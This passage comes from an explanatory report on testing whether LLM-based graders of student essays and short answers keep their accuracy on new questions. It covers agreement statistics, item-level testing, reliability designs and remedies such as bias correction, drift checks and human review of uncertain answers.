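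The same change of exemplars could do little harm to one model's accuracy and nearly eliminate another's. Llama's QWK on the ASAP essays had been at least .75, so a fall of 96.2 percent left it at about .03. Gemini's QWK rose 12.5 percent, so it must have started at .89 or lower, since the maximum is 1. In another test with exemplars from the right dataset, Gemini averaged .95 on these essays, so the gain may only mean that its starting QWK was unusually low.

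The ASAP results need a further caution. The collection consists of eight sets of essays with very different scales, from 0–3 to 0–60, and S-GRADES appears to calculate a single QWK for all of them. An invented example with six essays shows what this can do. Three of them are on a scale from 0 to 3 and three on a scale from 0 to 60:

| | Set A (0–3) | Set B (0–60) | QWK for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
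| Human scores | 1, 2, 3 | 30, 40, 50 | |
| Same score for every essay in a set | 2, 2, 2 | 40, 40, 40 | .96 |
| Perfect order, but wrong scale for set B | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | .06 |

Agreement can depend more on using the right scale for each essay set than on telling good essays from bad ones, so a grader that ranks every essay correctly can still have almost no agreement if it uses the wrong scale. This could also explain Llama's collapse, if the exemplars, which had scores from 0 to 6 or 0 to 16, led it to use the wrong scale. Converting the exemplars' scores to the scale of each essay set would test this.

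The same problem affects the test of random exemplar draws. Seuti and Ray Choudhury drew the exemplars for the ASAP essays three times, with the temperature at 0. The standard deviation of QWK was only .005 for Gemini, .010 for GPT-4o mini and .011 for Llama. They conclude that the choice of exemplars hardly matters, but they also write in their list of limitations that performance "varied substantially" with the draw. If a single QWK covers all eight scales, the draw could change many individual scores without changing the QWK much. The result is therefore weak evidence that random draws are harmless on a single question, such as the one about anaemia.

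### What item-specific training gains and loses

A grader trained on one item learns both the rule for credit and any other features that tend to accompany credit on that item. For example, a grader trained on the solar-cell question could do well by counting phrases like "the more ..., the more ...". This would work on new answers to the same question, because most students who write two such statements have probably covered both the angle and the lit area. Counting these phrases would be useless on a question that asks why the voltage changes.

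A general prompt doesn't contain such shortcuts, but it also lacks useful details, such as which vague wordings the teacher accepts. Sun and colleagues provide a way to see both sides of this trade-off with one model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets after different kinds of training. The figures are macro-F1:

| Dataset | Trained on this dataset | Trained on three other datasets | No training |
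|---|---|---|---|
| iStudio (English) | .898 | .713 | .491 |
| ALICE (German) | .696 | .567 | .553 |
| PT-ASAG (Portuguese) | .699 | .482 | .364 |

The first column gives the best of four variants, and the ALICE results are for new questions. Training on the three other datasets, all in English, helped a lot with another English dataset but hardly at all with the German one. Graders trained on the other datasets scored between .13 and .22 lower than graders trained on a dataset's own data. Most graders of overall levels lost less than that on new questions within the ALICE data, although the two measures differ.

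Training on other data can make a grader less accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on the English datasets to write out a score, its macro-F1 on ALICE was .396, compared with .553 without fine-tuning. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the same datasets, fell from .456 to .357 on the Portuguese answers.

One of these harmful habits seems to involve the layout of rubrics. In the researchers' own method, the model reads the score levels in order, so its reading of each level depends on those before it. Most of the training questions had three levels, while the Portuguese ones had four. When the researchers changed the method so that the model read each level independently, macro-F1 on the Portuguese answers rose by .069 to .125, depending on the model. The change also altered how the program calculated a score from the model's output, so the gain may not be due to the layout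 alone, but it appeared with all four models.

How much specialisation is worth depends on how often new questions come up. On concepts in the ALICE data, the fine-tuned Llama had a QWK of .833 on known questions and .646 on new ones, while GPT-5-mini had .704 on new ones. Suppose GPT-5-mini would also reach .704 on known questions. The fine-tuned model then does better on average if it has trained on more than a share p of the questions, where:

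.833p + .646(1 − p) = .704

This gives p = .31. The fine-tuned model suits a school that reuses the same questions every year, while the prompted one suits a teacher who writes a new quiz each week. On overall levels, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead even on new questions, so there was no trade-off.

One compromise is to share a model across tasks and train only a small set of extra weights for each. Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for 27 scoring tasks in *Efficient Multi-Task Inferencing with a Shared Backbone and Lightweight Task-Specific Adapters*. The average QWK was .848, compared with .888 for full fine-tuning. This approach takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning, but every new task still needs scored answers.

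Hand-written rules can carry over to new questions better than a trained model. *Automated Scoring of a German Written Elicited Imitation Test* compares the two on a language test in which people read a sentence and write it down from memory. Both had a QWK of about .87. The rules did better on new sentences and on very good or very bad responses, while the trained model did better on middling ones. The rubric for this test was simple enough to turn into rules, which would be much harder for explanations in biology.

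### What an average loss can hide

The fixed-label grader's QWK fell from .78 to .66 on the 22 new ALICE questions. Treated as an average over questions, this fall could come about in very different ways. In one extreme case, every question would have a QWK of .66. In another, 18 questions would stay at .78 and four would collapse to .12:

(18 × .78 + 4 × .12) / 22 = .66

In the first case, the grader is a little worse on every question, and a teacher can decide whether it is still good enough. In the second, it works as well as before on most questions, but a teacher with a new question has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting almost worthless scores. Results for each question would easily distinguish the two cases, because with about 140 answers per new question, a QWK of .66 has a standard error of roughly .05, so a question at .12 would stand out.

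Two graders can also have the same average score even though each is better on some questions. On the ten ASAP-SAS questions, Sun and colleagues compared single models, each trained on all ten, with earlier systems that had a separate model for each question. Their best single model averaged .791, the same as the best earlier system, but it was .082 better on question 8 and .059 worse on question 10. The model was trained on these questions, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer, but it shows that a general grader can match specialised ones on average and still be the wrong choice for a particular question.

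Averages over datasets can hide failures. In S-GRADES, Gemini had the same average QWK, .433, on essays and on short answers, which Seuti and Ray Choudhury describe as consistent performance. Yet on one set of engineering answers, with exemplars but no scoring principles in the prompt, its QWK was −.20, worse than chance. A grader can also fail on a single criterion within a question. When Gurin Schleifer and colleagues moved graders to a new item, the graders did no better than chance on one biology criterion.

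## How do you test whether a grader will work on new questions?

To test a grader on new questions, the tester draws a sample from all the questions it will have to score, compares its scores with people's scores on each one, and uses the results to estimate how well it will do on the rest. Collecting a thousand more answers to one question doesn't improve the estimate much, because those answers reveal little about how the grader does on other questions.

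### Choosing the items and the markers

The tester starts by writing down which questions the claim that the grader works is meant to cover. For example, a publisher might have 600 short-answer questions for 12- to 14-year-olds (300 in biology, 180 in chemistry and 120 in physics) and want one grader for all of them. The population would be those 600 questions, plus future ones that the same writers produce under the same rules. A good result would not show that the grader works on essays, in another language or with a different kind of rubric.

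The publisher then draws a random sample within each subject. For 30 items, that is 15 from biology, nine from chemistry and six from physics. The sample should also contain analytic and holistic rubrics, and easy and hard questions, in roughly the same proportions as the whole collection. Using whichever questions already have human scores is cheaper, but the questions that are hardest for models may be missing, as they were in some of the studies Hardy reviewed. Six items are far too few to support a separate claim about physics.

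Two people then score the responses to every item, without seeing each other's scores or the grader's. Their agreement shows how noisy the human scores are on that item. With about 120 responses per item, a QWK of .75 has a standard error of about .04. If some scores are rare, the tester can add responses with those scores and reweight the results to match the real mix of scores.

### Freezing the grader

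The tester has to stop changing the grader before running it on the held-out items. The tester records the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the number of runs, the rule that turns output into a score, and what the program does with output it can't read. The tester also writes down the standard for passing. Sunkavalli registered the plan for the essay study before collecting the data, which makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. The model version matters because an update can make a grader much harsher, as happened with Claude Sonnet in that study.

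A few-shot grader may need scored example responses from each new question. In that case, the tester sets the rule for choosing them in advance, such as "draw five responses with credit and five without, at random", and leaves the chosen examples out of the test. A good result then shows only that the grader works on new questions for which somebody has already scored some responses.

The frozen grader then scores the held-out items. If the tester rewords the prompt after a poor result, they need fresh items to test the new wording.

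The report should have a row for every item, with the number of responses, the QWK between the two human scorers, the grader's QWK with its margin of error, the difference in average scores and the number of unreadable outputs. It should also include each item's full table of human scores against grader scores.

### When there are too few items to set aside

Someone with only ten scored questions may not be able to spare any for a separate test. They can use *leave-one-item-out* testing instead, which means setting one question aside, tuning the grader on the other nine, and testing it on the one left out. They repeat this ten times, leaving out a different question each time.

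The tester has to choose the model and the prompt again in every round, using only the items that aren't left out. Suppose twelve candidate prompts all have a true average QWK of .70, and their measured averages on ten items vary by chance with a standard deviation of .03. The highest measured average will typically be 1.6 standard deviations above the true value, or about .75. If the tester uses all ten items to pick that prompt, its average over the "left-out" items will still be about .75, because every item helped to pick it. If the tester instead picks a prompt using nine items and tests it on the tenth, luck on the nine doesn't carry over, and the average over the ten rounds comes out near .70.

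This is known as *nested selection*. It applies equally to exemplars, pass marks and any decision to drop a model.

Different rounds may choose different prompts, so the result measures the method of choosing a prompt, not any one prompt. The tester then uses all ten items to choose the prompt for real use, which leaves none to test it on. If the rounds chose different prompts and their results varied widely, ten items were probably too few for choosing a prompt.

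You may have to leave closely related questions out of tuning together. The smoking and anaemia questions share ten criteria, so tuning on one provides information about the other. That is fine if you want to show that the grader works on new questions under the same rubric, but to show that it works on new rubrics, you have to leave out both questions at once.

### Separating the pairing from the luck of the sample

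The results of several graders on several items fit a simple model:

accuracy = overall mean + grader + item + grader-by-item interaction + sampling error

The grader term is a grader's general quality, and the item term is an item's general difficulty. The interaction is specific to one pairing of grader and item, such as Claude and the anaemia question, and the sampling error comes from which responses are in the test. Hardy's and Sunkavalli's data give some idea of how large the interaction can be.

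A table with one result for each pairing can't separate the last two terms. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies a similar model to AI benchmarks, points out that noise can't be calculated from a design with a single run. For graders, a method called the *bootstrap* can estimate most of the noise from the responses. If an item has 120 responses, a program draws 120 of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each response keeps its human score and its score from every grader. The program calculates QWK for 2,000 samples drawn this way and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

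Here is an invented example with two graders:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | .80 | .74 | .78 | .72 | .76 |
| Grader B | .76 | .72 | .50 | .70 | .67 |
| A minus B | .04 | .02 | .28 | .02 | .09 |

An item that is harder for both graders lowers both rows equally, so its difficulty cancels out in the bottom row. The average of the bottom row is A's general lead. The differences vary around that average because of interaction and sampling error, with a variance of .0161. If the bootstrap gives each difference a standard error of .045, sampling error accounts for .045² = .0020 of this, which leaves .0141 for interaction. Each difference contains the interactions of two graders, so the variance for one grader is half of that, which gives a standard deviation of .084. The pairing of a grader with an item therefore typically raises or lowers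 QWK by about .08. Nearly all of this variation comes from item 3, and four items are too few for a precise estimate.

The bootstrap should resample whole answers, or whole students if the same students answered several items. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* resampled individual criteria and acknowledges that this ignores the connection between criteria from the same answer. Intervals calculated that way are usually too narrow. The bootstrap also can't detect an unlucky draw of exemplars. The effect of that draw stays in the interaction unless the tester draws new exemplars and runs the grader again.

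### Which parts of the design to increase

*Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variation in scores by source. A first study estimates how much comes from students, tasks, markers and their combinations. Researchers then use these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more tasks or markers.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to a Chinese exam. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, scored every text from 0 to 6. These are the variances that affect how the email replies rank the students:

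| Source | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Student | .504 | .345 |
| Student-by-task | .297 | .433 |
| Student-by-marker | .054 | .021 |
| Student-by-task-by-marker, and remaining error | .088 | .396 |

One model's score on one email has a reliability of .29 as a measure of how well the student writes emails in general. This is the student variance divided by the total variance, or .345 / 1.195. Many studies instead report how well two markers agree on the same email. That counts the student-by-task variance as a lasting difference between students, and gives (.345 + .433) / 1.195 = .65. Reliability is also lower than agreement for human markers, at .53 compared with .85.

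The table also shows that adding tasks raises reliability more than adding markers. Using more tasks or markers divides the corresponding variances by the number used. Seven models scoring one email would reach a reliability of .41, while one model scoring four emails would reach .60.

Song and colleagues also estimated how much the graders' severity changed from one email to the other, which is a grader-by-item interaction. The standard deviation of this interaction was about 0.43 points for the models and 0.06 for the people. These figures are rough because they come from two emails and 30 students.

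The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses the same method to plan the grader. In its artificial data, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree almost perfectly, at .93, but the reliability is only .74 once the choice of prompt and model counts as a source of error. Some ways of improving it cost much less than others:

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per response | Reliability |
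|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) similarly found that the choice of model usually mattered most, while temperature and extra runs mattered much less. Messing recommends a small pilot in which many models score the same material.

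These calculations help to decide how many models, prompts and runs to average, and how many tasks each student should do. They can't estimate how well a grader will work on new questions unless the design includes a sample of questions, and in the tutorial all the responses answer the same one.

### What an average of .75 means for the next question

In this invented example, a tester freezes a grader and runs it on ten held-out items. The QWKs are 0.82, 0.78, 0.75, 0.80, 0.71, 0.77, 0.84, 0.52, 0.79 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.04.

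The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.090, so the standard error of the mean is 0.090 / √10 = 0.028. With ten results, a 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side, from about 0.69 to 0.82. The grader's average over the whole population of items is likely to fall in this range.

A teacher with one new question needs a different range. Part of the spread between the ten results is sampling error, so the variance of the true QWKs is about 0.0081 − 0.0016 = 0.0065. The uncertainty about a new item combines this with the uncertainty about the mean:

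0.75 ± 2.26 × √(0.0065 + 0.0008) = about 0.56 to 0.95

The grader might be excellent on the next question or too inaccurate to use, even though its average is known fairly well.

This second range depends heavily on the assumption that true QWKs follow a normal distribution. Ten results are too few to confirm that, and these ones make it doubtful. Without the 0.52, the variance of the other nine is 0.00164, hardly more than the 0.0016 expected from sampling error alone, so all nine could have the same true QWK of about 0.78. The low item is more than six standard errors below that. The grader therefore seems to work equally well on most items and fail on a few, and a normal distribution would describe that pattern poorly. The range is misleading at both ends, since it extends to 0.95 when no item scored above 0.84, and stops at 0.56 when one item scored 0.52.

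Reporting that nine items scored around 0.78 and one failed would be more useful. If the ten are a random sample, the grader could fail like this on anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent of all items in the population. Dropping the low item as an outlier would hide the most important result of the test. The tester should check it for a fault, such as mismatched scores, and keep it if there is none.

Adding items would help more than adding responses to each item. Doubling the responses to each of the ten items would only reduce the standard error of the mean from 0.028 to 0.027. Spreading the original 1,200 responses over 20 items would reduce it to 0.022 with no extra marking, although the result for each item would be less precise.

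### How many items are enough?

A simple calculation avoids the normal distribution altogether. If the grader fails on a share p of all items, the chance that n randomly chosen items all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table also gives the bound when one of the sampled items fails:

| Items tested | All pass: share that may fail | One fails: share that may fail |
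|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

A grader that passes on ten questions out of ten could still fail on a quarter of all questions. Even if it passed on all 22 questions that Sun and colleagues set aside from the ALICE data, it could still fail on 13 percent of similar questions. Lowering that upper bound on the failure rate to 1 percent takes 299 questions without a failure.

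The formula assumes a random sample, so it doesn't work for items picked by hand. It also assumes that the tester knows for certain which items passed. In the invented example, the standard error is 0.04, so the tester can't be sure that four of the results (0.71, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.77) are really above the pass mark of 0.70.

### What counts as a pass?

The most common standards come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them:

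- The QWK between grader and human is at least .70.
- It is less than .10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The average scores of grader and human differ by less than .15 standard deviations.

The threshold is .70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variance in the scores (.70² = .49). The grader in the invented example passes on average, with .75, but fails on the item with .52, so the tester needs to apply the rules to each item separately.

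Texas tests the scoring engine for its state tests on held-out responses to questions the engine was trained on. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives results for 24 reading and writing items, all of which met the state's criteria on a random sample of responses. Because the engine had separate models trained for each item, these results are good evidence of how well it grades those 24 items but no evidence of how well it would grade a new one.

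Sampling error can make a grader pass or fail an item by chance. A grader with a true QWK of exactly .70 on an item passes half the time. With a standard error of .04, the result has to be about .77 before the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true value is above .70. With the same standard error, a grader whose true QWK is .78 on each of 30 items has an even chance of falling below .70 on at least one, so the tester can decide beforehand to score a new batch of responses for any item that narrowly fails.

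Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". They evaluated automated scoring separately on each of four classroom science questions. Because little depended on the scores, they used a more lenient scale, on which a kappa of .61 counts as good.

A more serious criticism is that a grader can most easily match human agreement where the human scores are worst. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores and compared the same set of machine scores with different pairs of human markers. When the two people's scores correlated at .40, the machine's scores correlated at .69 with their average. When the two people's scores correlated at .80, the machine's correlation was .86, a much smaller lead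 over human agreement. For short answers, Texas allowed a grader to fall .10 short of human agreement and set no fixed minimum for QWK, so a grader could in principle pass with .40 on an item where two people agreed at only .50.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that human agreement is also too low a target when the reference is the average of two people's scores, because averaging removes some of their errors. If ρ is the reliability of one person's scores, the reliability of the average is ρ₂ = 2ρ / (1 + ρ). A grader as accurate as one person can reach a QWK of about √(ρ × ρ₂) against that average, and a perfect grader about √ρ₂. With ρ = .65, two people agree at about .65, but a grader as accurate as one of them would score about .72 against their average, and a perfect grader about .89. A grader that scores .66 therefore appears to have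 passed the human level but is still below it. These formulas assume that the two people's errors are random and independent.

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure that allows for human error, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE). If M is the grader's score and T is the average score that a response would get from a very large number of human markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

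This measure is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than giving everyone the average score. Nobody can observe T, but two human scores for each response in a sample are enough to estimate the size of the human error and subtract it. This is another reason to have two people score each item.

PRMSE has no accepted pass mark, and it can conflict with the other measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a PRMSE of .25 and a QWK of .86. The two figures probably come from different sets of responses, because a grader with that QWK and about the same average and spread as the human scores would have a PRMSE of at least .72. If so, the example is more a warning against estimating PRMSE from a small sample than evidence of a weakness in QWK.

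### Finding the responses that models get wrong

Item-level results show which questions cause trouble but not which answers. *Item response models* can help with that. Exam boards use them to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, put language models in the place of the students and students' responses in the place of the questions. The chance that a model grades a response correctly is:

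P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b + u))

Here θ is the model's general grading ability, b is the difficulty of the response, and u is how much better or worse that model does on that question. For example, if θ is 1, b is 0.5 and u is 0, the model has a 62 percent chance of grading the response correctly. If u is −1.5, the chance falls to 27 percent. The u term is the grader-by-item interaction again, on a different scale.

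Cong and colleagues had 17 small open models sort the answers in SciEntsBank and Beetle into five categories, such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". They divided the answers into fifths by difficulty. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1 percent. Low figures are inevitable because they counted an answer as difficult when these models got it wrong, so the differences between models are more informative. Models that lost accuracy quickly on harder answers in one dataset tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of .84.

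As responses got harder, the models more often chose "partially correct" for answers that belonged in other categories. They also often called hard, partially correct answers correct. Answers further in meaning from the reference answer tended to be harder, but no feature of the text correlated with difficulty above about .3, and length hardly mattered. A tester can't identify the hard responses from such features alone and has to run several models to find them.

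The difficulty estimates are reasonably stable. When Cong and colleagues split the 17 models into random halves, the estimates from the two halves correlated at .79. The method is less suited to measuring the interaction, because the fitting procedure pulls u towards zero more strongly than the other terms.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that people and models struggle with different cases. It compared human ratings of news summaries with those of 17 open models, after allowing for the quality of each summary and the severity of each rater. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its article was harder for the models, while judging coherence was harder for the people. A tester who rechecked only the responses on which two people disagreed would therefore miss many of the models' errors.

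A transfer test can include reading the ten or twenty hardest responses to each item alongside their human scores. If most of those responses leave the same step unstated, the rubric probably lacks a rule for it. If the human scores look wrong, they need checking before anyone blames the grader.

### What agreement can't show

A grader can pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing, because agreement with human markers is only part of the evidence that its scores are valid.

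*How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this with artificial scores that contain a deliberate bias towards longer responses. The average score across three models and four prompts has a correlation of .88 with the human average, a QWK of .72 with individual markers, and almost the same mean. It meets all the usual standards, yet for every 9.5 extra words it rises by 0.23 points relative to the human score, on a scale from 0 to 5. The bias appears only when the analyst compares the gap between model and human scores with the length of each response. Testers can run the same check for spelling errors, stock phrases or anything else that shouldn't earn marks.

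This check fails if the human markers have the same bias. It also can't show whether they rated what the researcher intended, which was the doubt about Narayanan's crowdworkers. Williamson and colleagues therefore ask for further evidence, including how the scores relate to independent measures and how they affect different groups of students. A science teacher could check whether students with high scores for explaining an experiment also do well when they carry one out. A grader with an overall QWK of .80 might still mark second-language students too harshly, and researchers would only see this by looking at those students' results separately.

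The test responses also come from students who may have expected a human reader. Once students know that a model will mark their work, some may try to earn credit by listing every technical term they remember. The grader's accuracy could be quite different on these answers, so people need to keep scoring a random sample of new answers after the grader is in use.

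## What can you do when a grader has not been shown to work on a question?

Few teachers can test a grader on dozens of held-out items before they need marks for a new question. They can still score some answers by hand, then use those scores to correct the grader, retrain it, or decide which answers a person should mark. Other remedies need no human scores, but most of them help less:

| Remedy | What it can fix | Human scoring needed | Evidence |
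|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the average | Marks that are too high or too low overall | 10 to 100 answers | Large gain on essays, but many wrong passes and fails remain |
| Rescoring a fixed set of answers | Unnoticed changes of model version | None to detect a change | 20 essays revealed four of five changes |
| Several calls and a majority vote | Random variation | None | No clear gain |
| More reasoning in each call | Some misjudged answers | None | Gain for some models only |
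| A panel of different models | Errors the models don't share | None | Modest gain |
| Fine-tuning | Misunderstood rules for credit | Often hundreds of answers | Large gain, especially on known questions |
| Sending uncertain answers to people | Errors made with low confidence | A scored sample, then a share of all answers | Good on average, erratic on new questions |

Even where the table says "none", someone needs a few human scores to check whether the remedy worked.

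### Correcting the average mark

The simplest correction is to score some answers by hand, calculate the average difference between those scores and the grader's, and add it to every mark the grader gives. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays, which are marked out of 1,000. For each of the twelve models, Sunkavalli estimated a correction from 10, 30 or 100 essays, applied it to 400 others, and repeated this 200 times. The average root mean square error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

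Scoring more than 100 essays would achieve almost nothing. A perfect correction removes the average gap and leaves the rest of the error:

remaining error = √(total error² − average gap²)

Across the twelve models this comes to 160 points on average, which 100 essays already reached. The formula also changes which model looks best:

| Model | Average gap from human marks | Error before correction | Error after a perfect correction |
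|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | 180 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 166 | 157 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the twelve before correction and would have the smallest after it, so it makes sense to correct the averages before choosing a model.

The corrected marks are still poor. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180. Part of the remaining error may come from the human marks, since the collection has only one set of scores per essay. Adjusting the spread of the marks as well as their average lowered the error to 154, but that extra improvement could be due to chance.

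Correcting a grader's average can still leave many essays with the wrong result. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged by the human marks. Correcting its average with 100 scored essays cut wrongful fails to 10 percent of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 percent, so 26 percent of essays still got the wrong result.

For example, suppose two essays have human marks of 700 and 500, and the grader gives them 400 and 460. The grader's marks are 170 points too low on average, so we add 170 to each and get 570 and 630. The better essay still fails, and the worse one now passes. Adding the same number to every mark doesn't change the order of the essays, and neither does stretching or shrinking the scale.

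A bad grader's errors may leave no gap in the average score to correct. On the anaemia item, Claude gave credit for about 56 percent of the criteria students had missed and withheld it for about 22 percent of those they had met. For answers that meet seven criteria, these errors nearly cancel out, so in a class of such answers Claude's average score would look right even though it made more than three errors per answer.

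### How few answers reveal a bias?

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how many scored essays it takes to notice that a model is too harsh or too generous. They started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95 percent confidence interval for the average gap excluded zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of their five models. The ranges cover two prompts and two parts of each dataset:

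| What the model scored | Average gap | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (1–5) | −1.04 to −0.95 | 5 |
| Cohesion (1–5) | −0.55 to −0.12 | 5 to 85 |
| Organisation (1–5) | −0.40 to −0.24 | 15 to 525 |
| Content (1–5) | +0.02 to +0.18 | 95 to 340, or more than the 6,508 available |
| Overall quality (1–6) | −0.39 to −0.05 | 20 to 1,460 |

A small sample is enough to find a large bias, and a bias that takes 1,460 essays to find is too small to matter much. But scores can be inaccurate even when the bias is small. When the prompt contained only the names of the traits, the gap on content was 0.18 points, yet QWK was only .39.

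Five essays is an optimistic minimum. Kucia and colleagues checked after every five essays and stopped at the first confidence interval that excluded zero, which makes false alarms more likely. Bootstrap intervals from five essays also tend to be too narrow. Measuring a bias also takes more essays than detecting it. If a model is one point too harsh and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over five essays has a standard error of 0.27. The teacher would know the marks are too low, but not whether to add half a point or a point and a half.

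### Checking for changes in the model

A correction may stop working when the provider updates the model. In Sunkavalli's study, scores dropped by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Correcting each version separately with 100 scored essays removed the drop on average, and left a difference of at most 13 points in 95 percent of trials.

A school can detect such a change by having the old and new versions score the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. This needs no human scores, but the school has to store the old version's scores in advance because providers withdraw models. For four of the five version changes in the study, a test with 20 essays had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting the change.

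The fifth change, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was only 19 points. The standard deviation of the differences between versions was at least 47 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of at least 10.5 points (47 / √20), and the shift is less than twice that. With 100 essays, the test detected the shift 99 percent of the time.

False alarms occurred in 4 to 6 percent of checks, so a school that checks every week should expect two or three a year. Tracking QWK instead requires human scores and is less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected even the 133-point change only 77 percent of the time. The fixed set should include answers to several questions, since an update could affect the grading of one question and not another.

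### More calls, more reasoning, more models

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, compared majority voting with longer reasoning. The data were 900 conversations in which an AI assistant asked students to explain their answers to three high-school mathematics questions. Three people scored every conversation on two or three yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the models' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with the majority of the three people:

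| Model | One call, minimal reasoning | Majority of seven calls | One call, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .750 | .761 | .742 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .756 | .767 | .763 |
| GPT-5.4 | .701 | .714 | .763 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .713 | .720 | .771 |

Voting produced no statistically significant gain. More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the two smallest models did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Reasoning was also cheaper than voting. For GPT-5.4, a low reasoning setting raised kappa to .760 and cost $3.95 per 1,000 calls, while voting with seven calls and no reasoning cost about $22.50 per 1,000 decisions. These figures combine three questions, so they don't show whether reasoning fixes a grader's performance on its worst question.

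How much voting can help depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in K votes, those votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

In their study of changing judges, Yang and colleagues found correlations of .94 to .97 for Qwen models that compared pairs of responses, so five votes are worth about one. For MiniMax models, the correlations were .66 to .71, so five votes are worth about 1.3.

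Different models share fewer errors, but they still share many. In the same study, mixed panels did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Frohn also summarises a study by Xue and colleagues, in which a panel of five different models beat repeated votes from one model, but its average QWK was no more than .60.

A panel is more useful when only one model fails, as on the anaemia item. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would have outvoted Claude wherever they agreed on a criterion. Comparing the models' scores would also have signalled a problem without any human scores. On average, Claude differed from the expert on 3.86 criteria and GPT-4o on 1.38, so the two models must have differed from each other on at least 3.86 − 1.38 = 2.48. On the smoking item, they can have differed on at most 0.91 + 1.40 = 2.31. A teacher who saw more disagreement on the anaemia item would have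 had a reason to score some answers by hand.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model the rule for giving credit if there are enough scored answers. *Learning from Scoring Disagreements* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot and fine-tuned versions of the same small models on the science questions in SciEntsBank. For Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning raised QWK from .50 to .73 on new answers to known questions, from .54 to .63 on new questions, and from .42 to .62 in new subjects.

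The researchers also tried to select the most useful answers for training. They chose answers on which a fine-tuned and a few-shot grader disagreed, or on which the fine-tuned grader's score was far from the human score, and trained the smaller Qwen3-4B further on them. QWK rose from .75 to .77 on known questions but hardly changed on new ones (.576 to .584).

The amount of human scoring needed varies widely. The fine-tuned biology grader was trained on 669 students' answers to each question. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on earlier years of a data-mining course and added 657 scored answers to 45 questions from the current exam, about 15 per question. They used an open model, partly because OpenAI has stopped offering organisations self-serve fine-tuning.

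### Which answers should a person mark?

The grader in CHiLLER calculates a probability for every possible mark and gives the most likely one. If that probability is below a threshold, the answer goes to the teacher. In a test on 180 answers, 12 of the grader's marks were wrong by two points or more:

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Exact agreement on the rest |
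|---|---|---|---|
| .45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
| .50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
| .60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

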